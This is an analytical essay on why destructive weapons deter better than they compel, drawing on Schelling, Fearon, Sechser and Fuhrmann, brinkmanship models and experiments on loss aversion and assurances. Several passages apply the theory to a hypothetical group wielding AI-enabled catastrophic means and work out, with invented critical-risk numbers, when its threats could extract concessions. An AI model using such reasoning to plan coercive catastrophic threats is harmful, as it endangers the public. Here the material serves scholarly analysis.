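# Why destructive weapons deter better than they compel

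## What it means to deter and to compel

Deterrence uses a threat to stop another party from doing something it has not yet done, while compellence uses a threat to make it change what it is doing or give something up. Scholars of international relations widely believe that compelling is harder than deterring, and the contrast is stark with nuclear weapons. When Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages in 1979, the United States had no reason to fear that any state would invade it, but it could not get the hostages back. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) reports that Iran's new government rejected the American demand for their release, and that the American threat of force had dissipated by the time Iran let them go in 1981.

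A single example proves little, and in this one the United States had nuclear weapons in 1979 but did not openly threaten to use them over the hostages. Strictly defined, a nuclear compellent threat is a demand to change the status quo, backed by an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use. Many demands by nuclear-armed states do not meet this definition.

### Coercion and brute force

Most of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War, and in particular from his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes brute force from coercion as the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force takes or destroys something directly, without needing the other party's compliance. Coercion threatens harm that the other party can avoid by complying.

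Brute force has to overcome the opponent's strength, and opposing strengths can cancel out. The power to hurt does not cancel in the same way, because two sides that can hurt each other may each become less willing to start a conflict, but neither loses any of its ability to hurt. Nuclear weapons are almost entirely a means of hurting. They let a state devastate an enemy without first defeating its army, but they can seize or hold very little. In Schelling's example, a hundred million Soviet deaths inflicted in retaliation would not physically stop a Soviet attack. The prospect of those deaths helps only if the attacker considers it beforehand and wants to avoid it.

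Brute force can achieve only what requires no collaboration. An army can expel people or kill them, but if it wants them to sign, pay or hand something over, it needs them to act. A raid that carried the hostages out of Tehran would have been brute force, while a threat meant to make Iran release them was coercion and depended on a decision by Iranians. The captors were using coercion too. Schelling regarded hostages as the purest case of the power to hurt, and Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, points out that captors who kill a hostage remove the other side's reason to concede. An American nuclear strike on the city where the hostages were held would have had much the same defect.

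NIDS (2019), from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, divides the uses of force into four types, based on whether force is used or threatened and whether the aim is to change the status quo or keep it. The status quo is the state of affairs before the threat. Offence uses force to change it, and defence uses force to keep it. Compellence uses threats to change it, and deterrence uses threats to keep it. In compellence, the challenger makes the demand and the target receives it.

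A state can threaten punishment, which means inflicting pain after an attack, or denial, which means making the attack fail. Biddle counts both as ways to deter. States that rely on nuclear weapons mostly threaten punishment.

### Who has to move, and by when

Schelling's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, uses two cars to explain why a party that deters can set up its threat and wait, while a party that compels has to start something. If I park across your road, I only have to sit there, and you decide whether we collide. If I am already parked and you want me gone, you can threaten to ram me, but I know you can still brake. To make the threat work, you have to go so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash.

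Threats of disproportionate destruction work better for deterrence than for compellence. A trip-wire can be set to cause destruction out of all proportion to the thing it guards, because if the threat works, the wire never goes off. Someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless other people move is in a worse position, since nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Compellent pressure therefore tends to involve starting harm and continuing it *until* the target yields, while deterrence threatens harm *if* the target acts. The challenger applying this pressure must be able to bear the harm for as long as it lasts. A blockade meets this requirement fairly well, but it is hard to see how a nuclear bombardment could.

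Schelling thought brinkmanship offered a way around this. It means pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. In his example of two men in a rowing boat, "Row, or I'll drown us both" is not a believable threat. A man who deliberately rocks the boat is harder to ignore, because he might tip it over without meaning to. But he faces the same danger, and the other man may have steadier nerves.

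The two kinds of threat also differ in timing. A deterrent threat such as "If you cross this line, we shoot" can stand forever, and whoever issued it hopes it will. A demand to leave needs a deadline, or the target can always put off leaving. If the deadline is too short, compliance is impossible, and if it is too long, compliance is unnecessary. Schelling treats a deadline as essential to compellence, but this is too strong as a description of what governments do. Sechser, who assembled a dataset of 210 compellent threats between states, reports that such threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis. He leaves deadlines out of his definition of compellence and treats their value as a hypothesis to test.

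A compellent demand can also be unclear about how much the other side must do. "Go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stop where you are" is plain. Some demands that look like simple requests to stop are also compellent, because the other party is already doing the thing and must change its behaviour. Schelling's examples include overflights, the occupation of an island and the holding of prisoners. In such cases, the side that objects must find some way to force the change.

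### Credibility and assurance

A threat is credible when the target believes that the threatening party would carry it out if defied. It does not have to hurt the target more than the party that makes it. For example, a pedestrian can stop a lorry by stepping in front of it, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian more than the driver.

A threat to defend oneself is easier to believe than a threat to defend an ally. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. UC San Diego's *Outline of Lecture 8* uses the usual terms, direct deterrence for protecting oneself and extended deterrence for protecting an ally. Extended deterrence takes work to make credible. The Western garrison in Berlin could not have held off the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that its soldiers could die in a way that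 would have made it impossible for Washington to stay out of the war.

Deterrence can also be general or immediate, depending on when the threat is made. General deterrence is a standing threat in ordinary relations, and it may never need to be stated. Immediate deterrence is a threat made in a crisis against an opponent who seems ready to act. In October 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would respond to a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as it would to a Soviet attack on the United States. This was immediate deterrence, and it was also extended deterrence for every country except the United States.

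This makes the opening example rather lopsided. If deterrence is why nobody invades the United States, it is general and direct deterrence, the easiest kind to make believable. The example compares this most favourable case of deterrence with compellence under difficult conditions, a demand made in a crisis over people held in a foreign capital. A fairer test would also include threats to protect allies and threats made once a crisis had begun.

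For a threat to work, the target must believe it and also have assurance, an explicit or implied promise that compliance will spare it the harm and further demands. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a choice only if he can assume that stopping will save him. In deterrence, this assurance usually builds without extra effort, because each day that the target holds back and is not attacked confirms the bargain. It can still fail, since a state that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first. The compellent version is "move back a mile and I won't shoot, and I won't then ask for a second mile", and the target cannot check the last part until it has given up the first mile. Schelling saw the same difficulty in the Cuban crisis, where nothing automatically prevented Washington from deciding, once the Soviet missiles had gone, that it wanted the anti-aircraft batteries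 out too.

### Whose status quo?

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what the status quo is, and often they don't. In June 2017, for example, a Chinese construction party began work on a mountain road at Doklam, near the point where India, China and Bhutan meet, and Indian troops came to stop it.

India's Ministry of External Affairs, in *Indo-China Border Issue* (2017), told parliament that the Chinese party had entered Bhutanese territory on 16 June and that China's actions had significantly changed the status quo. China's Foreign Ministry, in *The Facts and China's Position Concerning the Indian Border Troops' Crossing*, held that Doklam was Chinese under an 1890 convention between China and Britain. On that view, the road was a domestic matter and the change came on 18 June. According to Asia Times's summary of the document, 270 Indian soldiers with two bulldozers crossed the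 boundary that day in an attempt to alter "the status quo of the boundary". Bhutan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for a return to the position before 16 June, and also cited agreements with China that preserve the boundary as it stood before March 1959.

So the parties could date the status quo from at least three points, and the choice determines whether each threat counts as deterrent or compellent. If the status quo is that of 15 June, the Indian soldiers in front of the road crew were deterring further building, and the Chinese demand that they leave was compellent. If it is the line that Beijing reads in the convention of 1890, the Indians were forcing a change and the Chinese were only telling intruders to keep out. Each government could describe its own threat as deterrent in good faith. A similar problem arises along the much longer Line of Actual Control between India and China,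 where International Crisis Group found that merely clarifying the status quo had proved a huge challenge.

Scholars have argued over the same point because it determines whether a case counts as deterrence or compellence. Sechser recounts an objection that the political scientists Lebow and Stein made in 1989 to an earlier dataset on deterrence. The dataset classed American threats against China in the 1950s as deterrent because they protected Taiwan. Lebow and Stein argued that, from Beijing's perspective, the threats were compellent because they pushed China to accept the division of its country.

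Sechser avoids this problem by ignoring rightful ownership and calling a demand compellent only if it would change the physical situation that exists when the threat is made. His dataset leaves out the 1996 episode in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning each other to drop their claims, because the other side could comply by doing nothing. At Doklam, a demand that the road crew withdraw and a demand that the Indian soldiers withdraw would both be compellent. The rule is consistent, but it means that even a state that seizes territory one day and threatens anyone who tries to take it back the next counts as deterring when it makes that threat. The category can also change while a government's aim stays the same. The United States tried to deter the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba, and once the missiles were there it had to compel their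 removal.

### Successes that leave no event behind

Counting successes should show whether compelling is harder than deterring. This is at least possible for compellence, because we can observe whether the target complies with a demand. Sechser codes each of his episodes as full, partial or no compliance. He separately records whether the challenger went on to get its way by force, so Iraq's expulsion from Kuwait after it rejected American demands does not count as a successful threat. Some observable outcomes still require judgement. The United States eventually got its hostages back from Iran, for example, but Sechser does not credit the threat.

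Successful deterrence leaves no visible change in behavior to show that the threat worked. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe, and its leaders said they had never intended to. The American threat may have stopped them, or they may have been telling the truth. Schelling commented that "no one can be sure". If the threat is in place early enough, the other side may never explicitly decide against attacking, so even complete access to its archives might not settle the matter. But when the Soviet government withdrew its missiles from Cuba, it could hardly claim that it had been about to remove them anyway. Such visible compliance makes the effect of a threat easier for historians to identify, but it is also more humiliating for the target, which gives it another reason to refuse.

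Most claims about nuclear peace have this difficulty. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, writes that the great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, largely because nuclear weapons let them deter each other. That may well be true, but the evidence is the absence of a war, which other explanations could also account for.

There is also no obvious way to turn the blank record of deterrence into a success rate. If every quiet year counts as a success, deterrence looks almost perfect, even for a state that nobody wanted to attack. Counting only crises limits the tally to cases where the standing threat has already failed to prevent a crisis. Sechser notes that some of the most important deterrent threats work without anyone stating them, so a list of explicit threats misses them. Success rates for compellence and deterrence are therefore not directly comparable,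 and a gap between them does not by itself measure how much harder it is to compel.

It matters in practice how strong the asymmetry remains after accounting for these problems. Downes and Glaser (2024) observe in *Compelling with the Bomb* that if nuclear weapons do have compellent value, their spread could threaten the status quo. They also think both sides of the existing debate have drawn conclusions the evidence does not warrant. Another question is whether the asymmetry would hold for a group that is not a state. When others decide how to divide power and resources after advanced AI transforms the economy, they might give a group no say and no share, even though it has some AI-enabled means of causing catastrophe. Could that group demand a lasting share, or could it only make others afraid to suppress it?

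## Why bargaining theory expects destructive threats to protect more than they extract

Threats of destruction appear much better for protection than for extraction once we drop two assumptions of the simplest bargaining models. These models assume that a party will carry out its threat if the target refuses, and that the target need not worry about what happens after it gives in. They therefore imply that a party with a terrible weapon can demand a share of whatever others hold, and a larger share the more harm it can do, which is the opposite of what most scholars believe about nuclear weapons.

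### Deals that both sides prefer to war

The standard model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which tries to explain why states fight when fighting harms both sides. Two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1, such as a strip of territory, that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also inflicts losses of cA on A and cB on B, whichever side wins. The expected value of war is therefore p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

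A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − cA to war. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means A gets less than p + cB. Because both costs are positive, there are always divisions between p − cA and p + cB, and both sides prefer any of them to war.

Fearon gives the example of two people splitting $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so neither should accept less than $30. But any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

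In Fearon's model, the costs of war are relative to the value of the stake, so a state with little to gain by winning has a high cost of war even if it expects to suffer little damage.

The result needs some assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks is very strong. There has to be a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can be a gambler who prefers a coin toss for everything to a certain half. And the stake has to be divisible, which it usually is, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. (Mafia families, he notes, have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.)

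If a deal always exists, war must result from something that stops the two sides from finding or keeping it. Fearon emphasizes two such obstacles. One is private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent. If both people in the $100 example are certain they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

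### What the weapon adds on paper

Suppose A gains a weapon that can devastate B but cannot take or hold anything. The weapon raises cB but does not change p. In the $100 example, say it raises B's cost of fighting from $20 to $50. Fighting is now worth nothing to B, so B should accept any split that leaves it with something. A would still accept no less than $30, but the most it can hope for has risen from about $70 to nearly $100.

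Sechser adapts the model to compellence in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. The target already owns the whole stake, the challenger demands part of it, and the target either hands that part over or fights. If both sides know each other's costs, the challenger demands p + cT, where p is its chance of seizing the stake and cT is the target's cost of war, and the target concedes. The model therefore allows a challenger with no army, and so no chance of seizing the stake (p = 0), to gain cT.

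The weapon looks less useful once Sechser adds uncertainty. The target may be tough, with a low cost of war, or weak, with a high one, and the challenger does not know which. The challenger can make a small demand that either kind would accept, or a large demand that only a weak target would accept. The large demand is better if the probability that the target is tough is below a threshold. This threshold is the weak target's cost of war minus the tough target's, divided by the sum of the challenger's cost and the weak target's cost.

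Suppose war would cost a tough target 10, a weak target 40 and the challenger 20. The threshold is 30/60, or 50%. If the challenger doubles the harm it can do, the targets' costs become 20 and 80, and the threshold rises to 60/100, or 60%. The challenger now demands more and accepts a higher risk of refusal. Sechser concludes that greater military power can make a challenger's threats more likely to fail, so a weapon could increase what its owner demands without making those demands succeed more often.

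All these versions assume that war follows automatically when the target refuses, but a real challenger can back down. If it does, it neither gains nor loses any of the stake. If it carries out the threat, it gets p − cC, where cC is its own cost of war. When p is zero and using the weapon has any cost, carrying out the threat is worse than backing down. The target can foresee this, so it refuses, and the challenger backs down.

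In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) reach the same result for a dispute that can go on forever. A party can extract no payment if its only threat is all-or-nothing and it would lose by carrying the threat out. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, Ellsberg (1968) treats this problem as normal for threats. Carrying out a threat is usually costly or irrational, which makes it implausible from the start.

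### Why using the weapon would be a bad bargain

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) conclude in *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* that nuclear weapons may be useful for deterrence and self-defence but not for coercion, by which they mean compellence. They give their reasons in the book's next chapter, *Standoffs*.

Compellent threats often concern a city or a piece of territory, which a target may hand over if it expects to lose it anyway. A nuclear arsenal does little to create that expectation because nuclear weapons cannot seize territory, and a nuclear strike could destroy what is in dispute. In the bargaining model, the arsenal therefore does not change p, the challenger's probability of taking the disputed item by force.

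Using the weapon would also seriously harm the state that used it. Sechser and Fuhrmann list sanctions, diplomatic isolation, and other states aligning against the attacker or acquiring nuclear weapons of their own. These consequences raise cC. A challenger rarely has enough at stake to justify them, because it usually wants some territory or a change in policy and will survive without it. Fearon's model measures costs against the value of the stake, so the same sanctions and isolation count for more when the stake is modest.

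A state that threatens to retaliate against an attack on its existence would face many of the same consequences if it carried out the threat, but they matter less to it because it is about to lose nearly everything. So most of the difference between deterring and compelling comes from what the two sides have at stake. There can be exceptions when a challenger has a great deal at stake or a defender has very little.

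Taken alone, the inability to seize the prize is the weakest part of the theory, because an extortionist who could never run a shop can still make the shopkeeper pay by threatening to burn it down. But arson does the extortionist little harm, whereas a nuclear attack would do considerable harm to any state that launched it. An earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), argues that compellent threats are more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the disputed item and if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm, and that nuclear weapons meet neither condition.

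The opposing view, which *Standoffs* calls the nuclear coercionist school, holds that few issues short of national survival are worth suffering a nuclear attack over, so a target should give way to a nuclear-armed challenger even if the challenger never mentions its arsenal. A narrower version applies only to targets that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

This argument has some force, because even a small chance of an enormous loss can give a target reason to concede. If a target sees a 1% chance of losing something worth 1,000, it should give up as much as 10 to remove the risk. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that the chance of nuclear use in most of these crises is so low that the challengers often rule it out. They also know of no senior American official who suggested using nuclear weapons when the United States threatened Serbia over Kosovo in 1999. We cannot determine from bargaining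 theory how low the chance is, or whether targets think it is as low as challengers do.

### Paying once and being asked again

Even a believable threat needs assurance, meaning the target must expect that complying will spare it both punishment and further demands. Carrying out the threat would badly hurt the challenger too, so a challenger that has got what it wanted has no reason to do it. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion and nuclear proliferation, observes that bargaining models therefore tend to treat assurance as automatic. But the challenger may still have good reason to make another demand, because it still has the weapon and has just learned that the target will give in.

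The same introduction describes an "assurance dilemma", in which whatever a challenger does to make its threat more believable makes its promise of restraint less believable. It adds that a target could suffer after complying if the challenger has other demands outstanding, a second party imposes its own punishment, or the concession reveals information that invites new threats. A challenger can address each of these risks, for example by separating its demands so that a partial concession brings partial relief. Experimenters have tested whether some assurances work.

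Sechser models the fear of another demand by adding a second round of bargaining. A weak target that concedes in the first round shows that it is weak and can expect a large demand in the second. If it refuses, the challenger thinks it is tough and demands less next time. Refusing means war in the first round, but some weak targets will accept war to avoid a worse demand later.

Suppose the stake is 100, the challenger has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost a tough target 10 and a weak one 40, as before. A weak target facing a single demand would give up as much as 90. If it values a second dispute at half the first, after allowing for the chance that the second never happens, it would give up only 75. If it is sure that a second, equally important dispute is coming, it would give up no more than 60, which is the most a tough target would ever give up.

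This problem is much worse for compellence than for deterrence. According to Sechser, Posen argued in 1996 that yielding to a compellent threat invites future predation, while yielding to a deterrent threat does not. A state that calls off an invasion has not handed over anything or shown that others can take what it has by threatening it.

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that challengers could offset the damage a concession does to a target's reputation by demanding less or offering something in return. This may make a bargain possible, but the challenger then gains less than its power to hurt would seem to allow.

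Spreading the payments out can also help. Schwarz and Sonin point out that a single large payment gives an aggressor no reason to keep the peace the next day, unless somebody can enforce the agreement. With a stream of payments, the aggressor keeps the peace as long as the remaining payments are worth more to it than a war. Some medieval cities bought off stronger neighbours this way, with annual contributions. Such a deal may be impossible if both sides dislike risk and each payment makes the recipient stronger, because the target may prefer to fight while it still can. This version also assumes that the aggressor expects to profit from war. A party that would lose by carrying out its threat could not collect even an annual tribute this way, because the target could stop paying.

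### Threatening a risk

Brinkmanship might give such a party a believable threat, as it does for the man who rocks the boat in Schelling's example. Schelling (1980) devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to the threat that leaves something to chance.

Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the logic with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had copies of Louis XV's secret correspondence about invading Britain. He wanted money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything would have made him a hated traitor in both countries, so the king's government found his demands ridiculous. D'Eon published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the letters and vague hints about the rest. Each hint made it slightly more likely that the English would discover what he had and try to steal it. France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

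In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the challenger can take a visible action that has a fixed chance of starting a war. Suppose the action has a 5% chance of starting a war in which the challenger would lose 100, and a 95% chance of restoring payments worth 20. The expected loss is 5 and the expected gain is 19, so the challenger will take the action whenever the target stops paying. The target knows this and keeps paying. Schwarz and Sonin show that such a challenger can extract nearly everything the target would give up to avoid war, even though war would hurt them both.

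This reversal depends on delicate conditions. The target must expect the challenger to punish every missed payment, and the challenger must expect that leaving one unpunished would end the payments for good. The model also has other equilibria, including some in which wars occur. The challenger must also be able to divide its threat into small parts, and Schwarz and Sonin doubt that nuclear weapons allow this. They suggest that an air force able to do comparable damage with conventional bombs may be better at extracting concessions, because it can do the damage a little at a time.

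States can create a partial nuclear risk. *Standoffs* mentions nuclear alerts and moving missiles forward. But Sechser and Fuhrmann expect leaders to avoid brinkmanship most of the time, because it is damaging and leaders prefer to stay in control. Kroenig, however, argues that a larger arsenal makes a state more willing to run such risks.

The risk also falls on both sides. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) therefore models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that both sides play over time. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) formally models conventional wars that could turn nuclear by accident, and shows that a shared risk can weaken a defender as well as a challenger.

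Schram builds on work by the political scientist Robert Powell. In Powell's 2015 model, as Schram describes it, the defender can directly set the level of nuclear risk in a conventional war without changing its chance of winning, and adding conventional forces always increases the danger of escalation. In Schram's model, the risk depends on how long the war lasts. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for a false alarm or a misread map, so overwhelming force can reduce the nuclear risk by ending a war quickly.

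For deterrence to work in Schram's model, the defender must be strong enough to prefer fighting to giving way, and the challenger must expect that fighting would not be worth it. Nuclear risk makes war worse for both, so it discourages the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. Which effect matters depends on how much the two sides value the prize.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows both effects. Let v be the value of the prize to each side and k the running cost of war, including the expected nuclear loss. With a suitable choice of units, the defender will fight only if its chance of winning is at least 1 − v/k, and the challenger will hold back only if the defender's chance is at least v/k. Deterrence requires the defender's chance to reach the higher of these two thresholds. If the prize is worth 4 and nuclear risk raises the cost of war from 5 to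 8, the required chance falls from 80% to 50%, which makes deterrence easier. If the prize is worth only 1, the same increase in cost raises the required chance from 80% to 88%, because the higher threshold is now the defender's own condition for fighting.

Schram's model covers only deterrence, and only in crises between two nuclear-armed states where neither's survival is at stake. But it counts against the idea that nuclear risk always favours the defender, because a defender that cares little about the prize can also back down.

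### Critical risk

Brinkmanship makes the outcome depend on how much danger each side will tolerate. A party's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it would accept rather than give way. Let W be its payoff if the other side yields, S its payoff if it yields itself, and D its payoff in a disaster. If it holds firm and the chance of disaster is r, it can expect (1 − r)W + rD. Holding firm and yielding are equally good when that sum equals S, which gives

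r = (W − S)/(W − D).

A party's critical risk is what it would lose by yielding instead of winning, divided by what it would lose in a disaster instead of winning. If both sides raise the risk step by step and know each other's payoffs, the one with the lower critical risk should give way first.

In a hypothetical example, a group holds 10 units of a resource and a stronger party holds 90. The group could threaten a disaster to stop the stronger party from suppressing it and taking its 10 units, or it could use the same threat to demand 20 more. All the payoffs below are invented.

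| Party and situation | W | S | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group resisting suppression | 10 | −100 | −110 | 92% |
| Party trying to suppress it | 100 | 90 | −100 | 5% |
| Group demanding 20 more | 30 | 10 | −100 | 15% |
| Target that believes the demand is final | 90 | 70 | −100 | 11% |
| Target that expects two more such demands | 90 | 30 | −100 | 32% |

When the group resists suppression, it will tolerate far more risk than the suppressor will. Suppression would be almost as bad for the group as the disaster, so the group would accept a 92% risk of disaster to avoid it. The suppressor would gain only 10 and could lose 200, so it gives way at a 5% risk. Even if removing the group were worth 100 to the suppressor instead of 10, its critical risk would rise only to about 34%. The protective threat would therefore work even if these numbers were far off.

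The demand for 20 more is a much closer contest. If the target believes the demand is final, both sides have 20 at stake, and the group comes out slightly ahead because it would lose less in a disaster. Its critical risk is 20/130 (15.4%), against the target's 20/190 (10.5%). But a target that expects two more demands of the same size counts yielding as a loss of 60, which raises its critical risk to 32%, about twice the group's. Even a 50% chance of one more demand would raise the target's critical risk to 16%, just above the group's. The same threat with the same weapon can therefore succeed or fail depending on whether the target believes this demand is the last.

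This comparison assumes that the group wants only 20 and that the target wrongly suspects it of wanting more. If the group does plan to make two more demands and expects to succeed, its own W rises to 70 and its critical risk to 35%, slightly above the target's 32%. Suspicion hurts an honest challenger most, because the target resists as if it could lose 60 units, while the challenger will only accept the risk that a gain of 20 justifies.

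A difference as small as 15% against 11% should not carry much weight in any case. (The example also makes disaster slightly worse for the group when it resists suppression, and using −110 throughout would lower its 15% to 14%.) In *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, Carlson and Dacey (2008) studied versions of the deterrence game in which players judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They found that the challenger's decision whether to threaten can be highly sensitive to the model's exact values, and that even very small changes in the value of the status quo can affect it.

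The formula is also a simplification. Real parties have to guess each other's payoffs, and each has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, as Fearon pointed out. The risk may not rise in small, visible steps, and disaster may come before either side reaches its limit. The formula allows only two choices, holding firm or yielding, so the target cannot offer 10 instead of 20 or try to destroy the weapon. It gives equal weight to equal gains and losses, though people often seem to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. This would tend to strengthen whichever side was being asked to give something up.

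### Challengers with much to gain or little to lose

Under the formula, a challenger can also have a high critical risk if it badly needs what it is demanding. Suppose the group values the extra 20 units at 60, perhaps because it cannot live decently without them, while the target still loses only 20 by giving them up. The group would then accept a 35% risk, which is more than even a target that expects two more demands would accept.

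A challenger with little to lose is also hard to face down. If the group's present position is worth −80 instead of 10, a gain of 20 would bring it to −60, and disaster at −100 is not much worse than its present position. Its critical risk for the same demand is 20/40, or 50%. Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory allows for such a case. They say that challengers will struggle to threaten nuclear punishment credibly "except under extreme circumstances", and a challenger this desperate may be in such circumstances.

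A challenger without these advantages can try to compensate. Ellsberg lists four techniques that make a threat easier to believe: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would lose by backing down, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or actually being irrational. But a challenger that seems irrational also makes a poor partner for a lasting agreement, so the last technique is especially prone to the assurance dilemma.

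Desperation has the same drawback. After the group at −80 wins its first 20, it is still at −60, and its critical risk for another demand of 20 is 33%. The target can calculate this in advance, so it has good reason to expect a second demand. A larger settlement might be safer for the target. If the settlement raised the group to 10, the group's critical risk for a further 20 would fall to 15%, because the group would then have something to lose.

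## Experiments on losses, promises and simulated crises

In many experiments, people ask for far more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect and usually explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Loss aversion, which the formula for critical risk leaves out, could help explain why compellent threats so often fail.

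### The price of a mug

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and let them sell the mugs to the rest. The people who most wanted a mug were equally likely to be in either half, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. In a session with 44 Cornell students and 22 mugs, that meant 11 trades, but each of the four rounds produced between one and four. In one of the experiments, the median owner wanted $5.75 for a mug and the median buyer would pay only $2.25.

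The students also traded tokens to which the experimenters had assigned cash values. These tokens changed hands about as often as theory predicts, so the students had not simply misunderstood the market.

Another version added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether to take a mug or the money. The sellers faced the same choice, except that they already had their mugs. The median seller valued a mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from the owners' reluctance to give up their mugs, and very little from the buyers' reluctance to part with money.

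Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, connect this to a general preference for the status quo, since the losses from a change count for more than its gains. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) applies the same idea to threats. It notes that standard expected-utility theory has no built-in reason why deterring should take less effort than compelling. Prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, does have one. A party that obeys a deterrent threat forgoes a gain, while a party that obeys a compellent threat accepts a loss.

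In the critical-risk formula, loss aversion makes the side issuing the demand more timid rather than making the target more stubborn. With gains and losses weighted equally, the group that holds 10 units and demands 20 more has a critical risk of 15%, against 11% for a target that believes the demand is final. If losses count double, the target's critical risk stays at 11%, because conceding and disaster are both losses for it and both double. The group's critical risk falls to 8%, below the target's, because the 110 it could lose now counts as 220, while the 20 it could gain still counts as 20.

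Doubling losses also makes an aggressor easier to deter. The stronger party that wanted to take the group's 10 units would have accepted a 5% risk before, but now accepts less than 3%.

This assumes that the group treats its present 10 units as the reference point. If it thinks the other 20 are already rightfully its own, failing to get them is also a loss, and its limit goes back to 15%. At Doklam, India and China each claimed to be defending the status quo, so both may have felt they were being asked to give something up.

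Economists have also disputed whether the endowment effect is real. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) first reproduced the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs, using procedures close to the original ones. When they trained participants in how the pricing worked, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap disappeared. They argue that the gap reflects misunderstandings of the experiment, not necessarily loss aversion. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment with the same safeguards and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets.

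In their review *The Endowment Effect*, Ericson and Fuster (2013) still consider loss aversion the leading explanation for the effect, but they give a large role to what people expect to have, as well as what they own. This matters for coercion because a government that already expects to lose a province may not see giving it up as a new loss.

So loss aversion is a plausible contributor to the asymmetry, but the doubling in the example above is not an estimate of its effect. The mug experiments also involve no threats. A student who refuses to sell keeps the mug, whereas a government that refuses a nuclear demand might lose far more than it was asked to give up.

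### Whether power spoils a promise

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested whether greater power makes a challenger's assurances less believable. They ran the experiment in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans.

Respondents acted as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. American experts in the story took this threat to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

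The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or followed it with pressure for more concessions. Respondents then rated how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States agreed. They also chose among four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

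| Change in the story | Belief in China's promise (five-point scale) | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | +0.34 | about 0 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's promise less believable, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, and respondents became more willing to give way. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but does not show that greater power makes coercion less effective overall. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the weaker promise could outweigh the stronger threat when the target already believes the threat. This is reasonable, but they did not test it. Their median respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out the threat, so extra power had much room to make it more believable.

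Power also had only a small effect on trust. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how much respondents believed the promise, and China's record accounted for about 2%.

Cebul and colleagues estimate that a good record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, and it did not weaken the threat. The other respondents had read that China went back to Vietnam with more demands, so the 13% is the difference between a good record and a bad one. A challenger making its first demand has no record, and the experiment did not measure how much people would trust one.

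In Sechser's model, targets resist partly to look tough. Cebul and colleagues think a target may instead expect another demand whatever it does, so it gains nothing by conceding. Both explanations predict more resistance to a challenger with a reputation for making repeated demands, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

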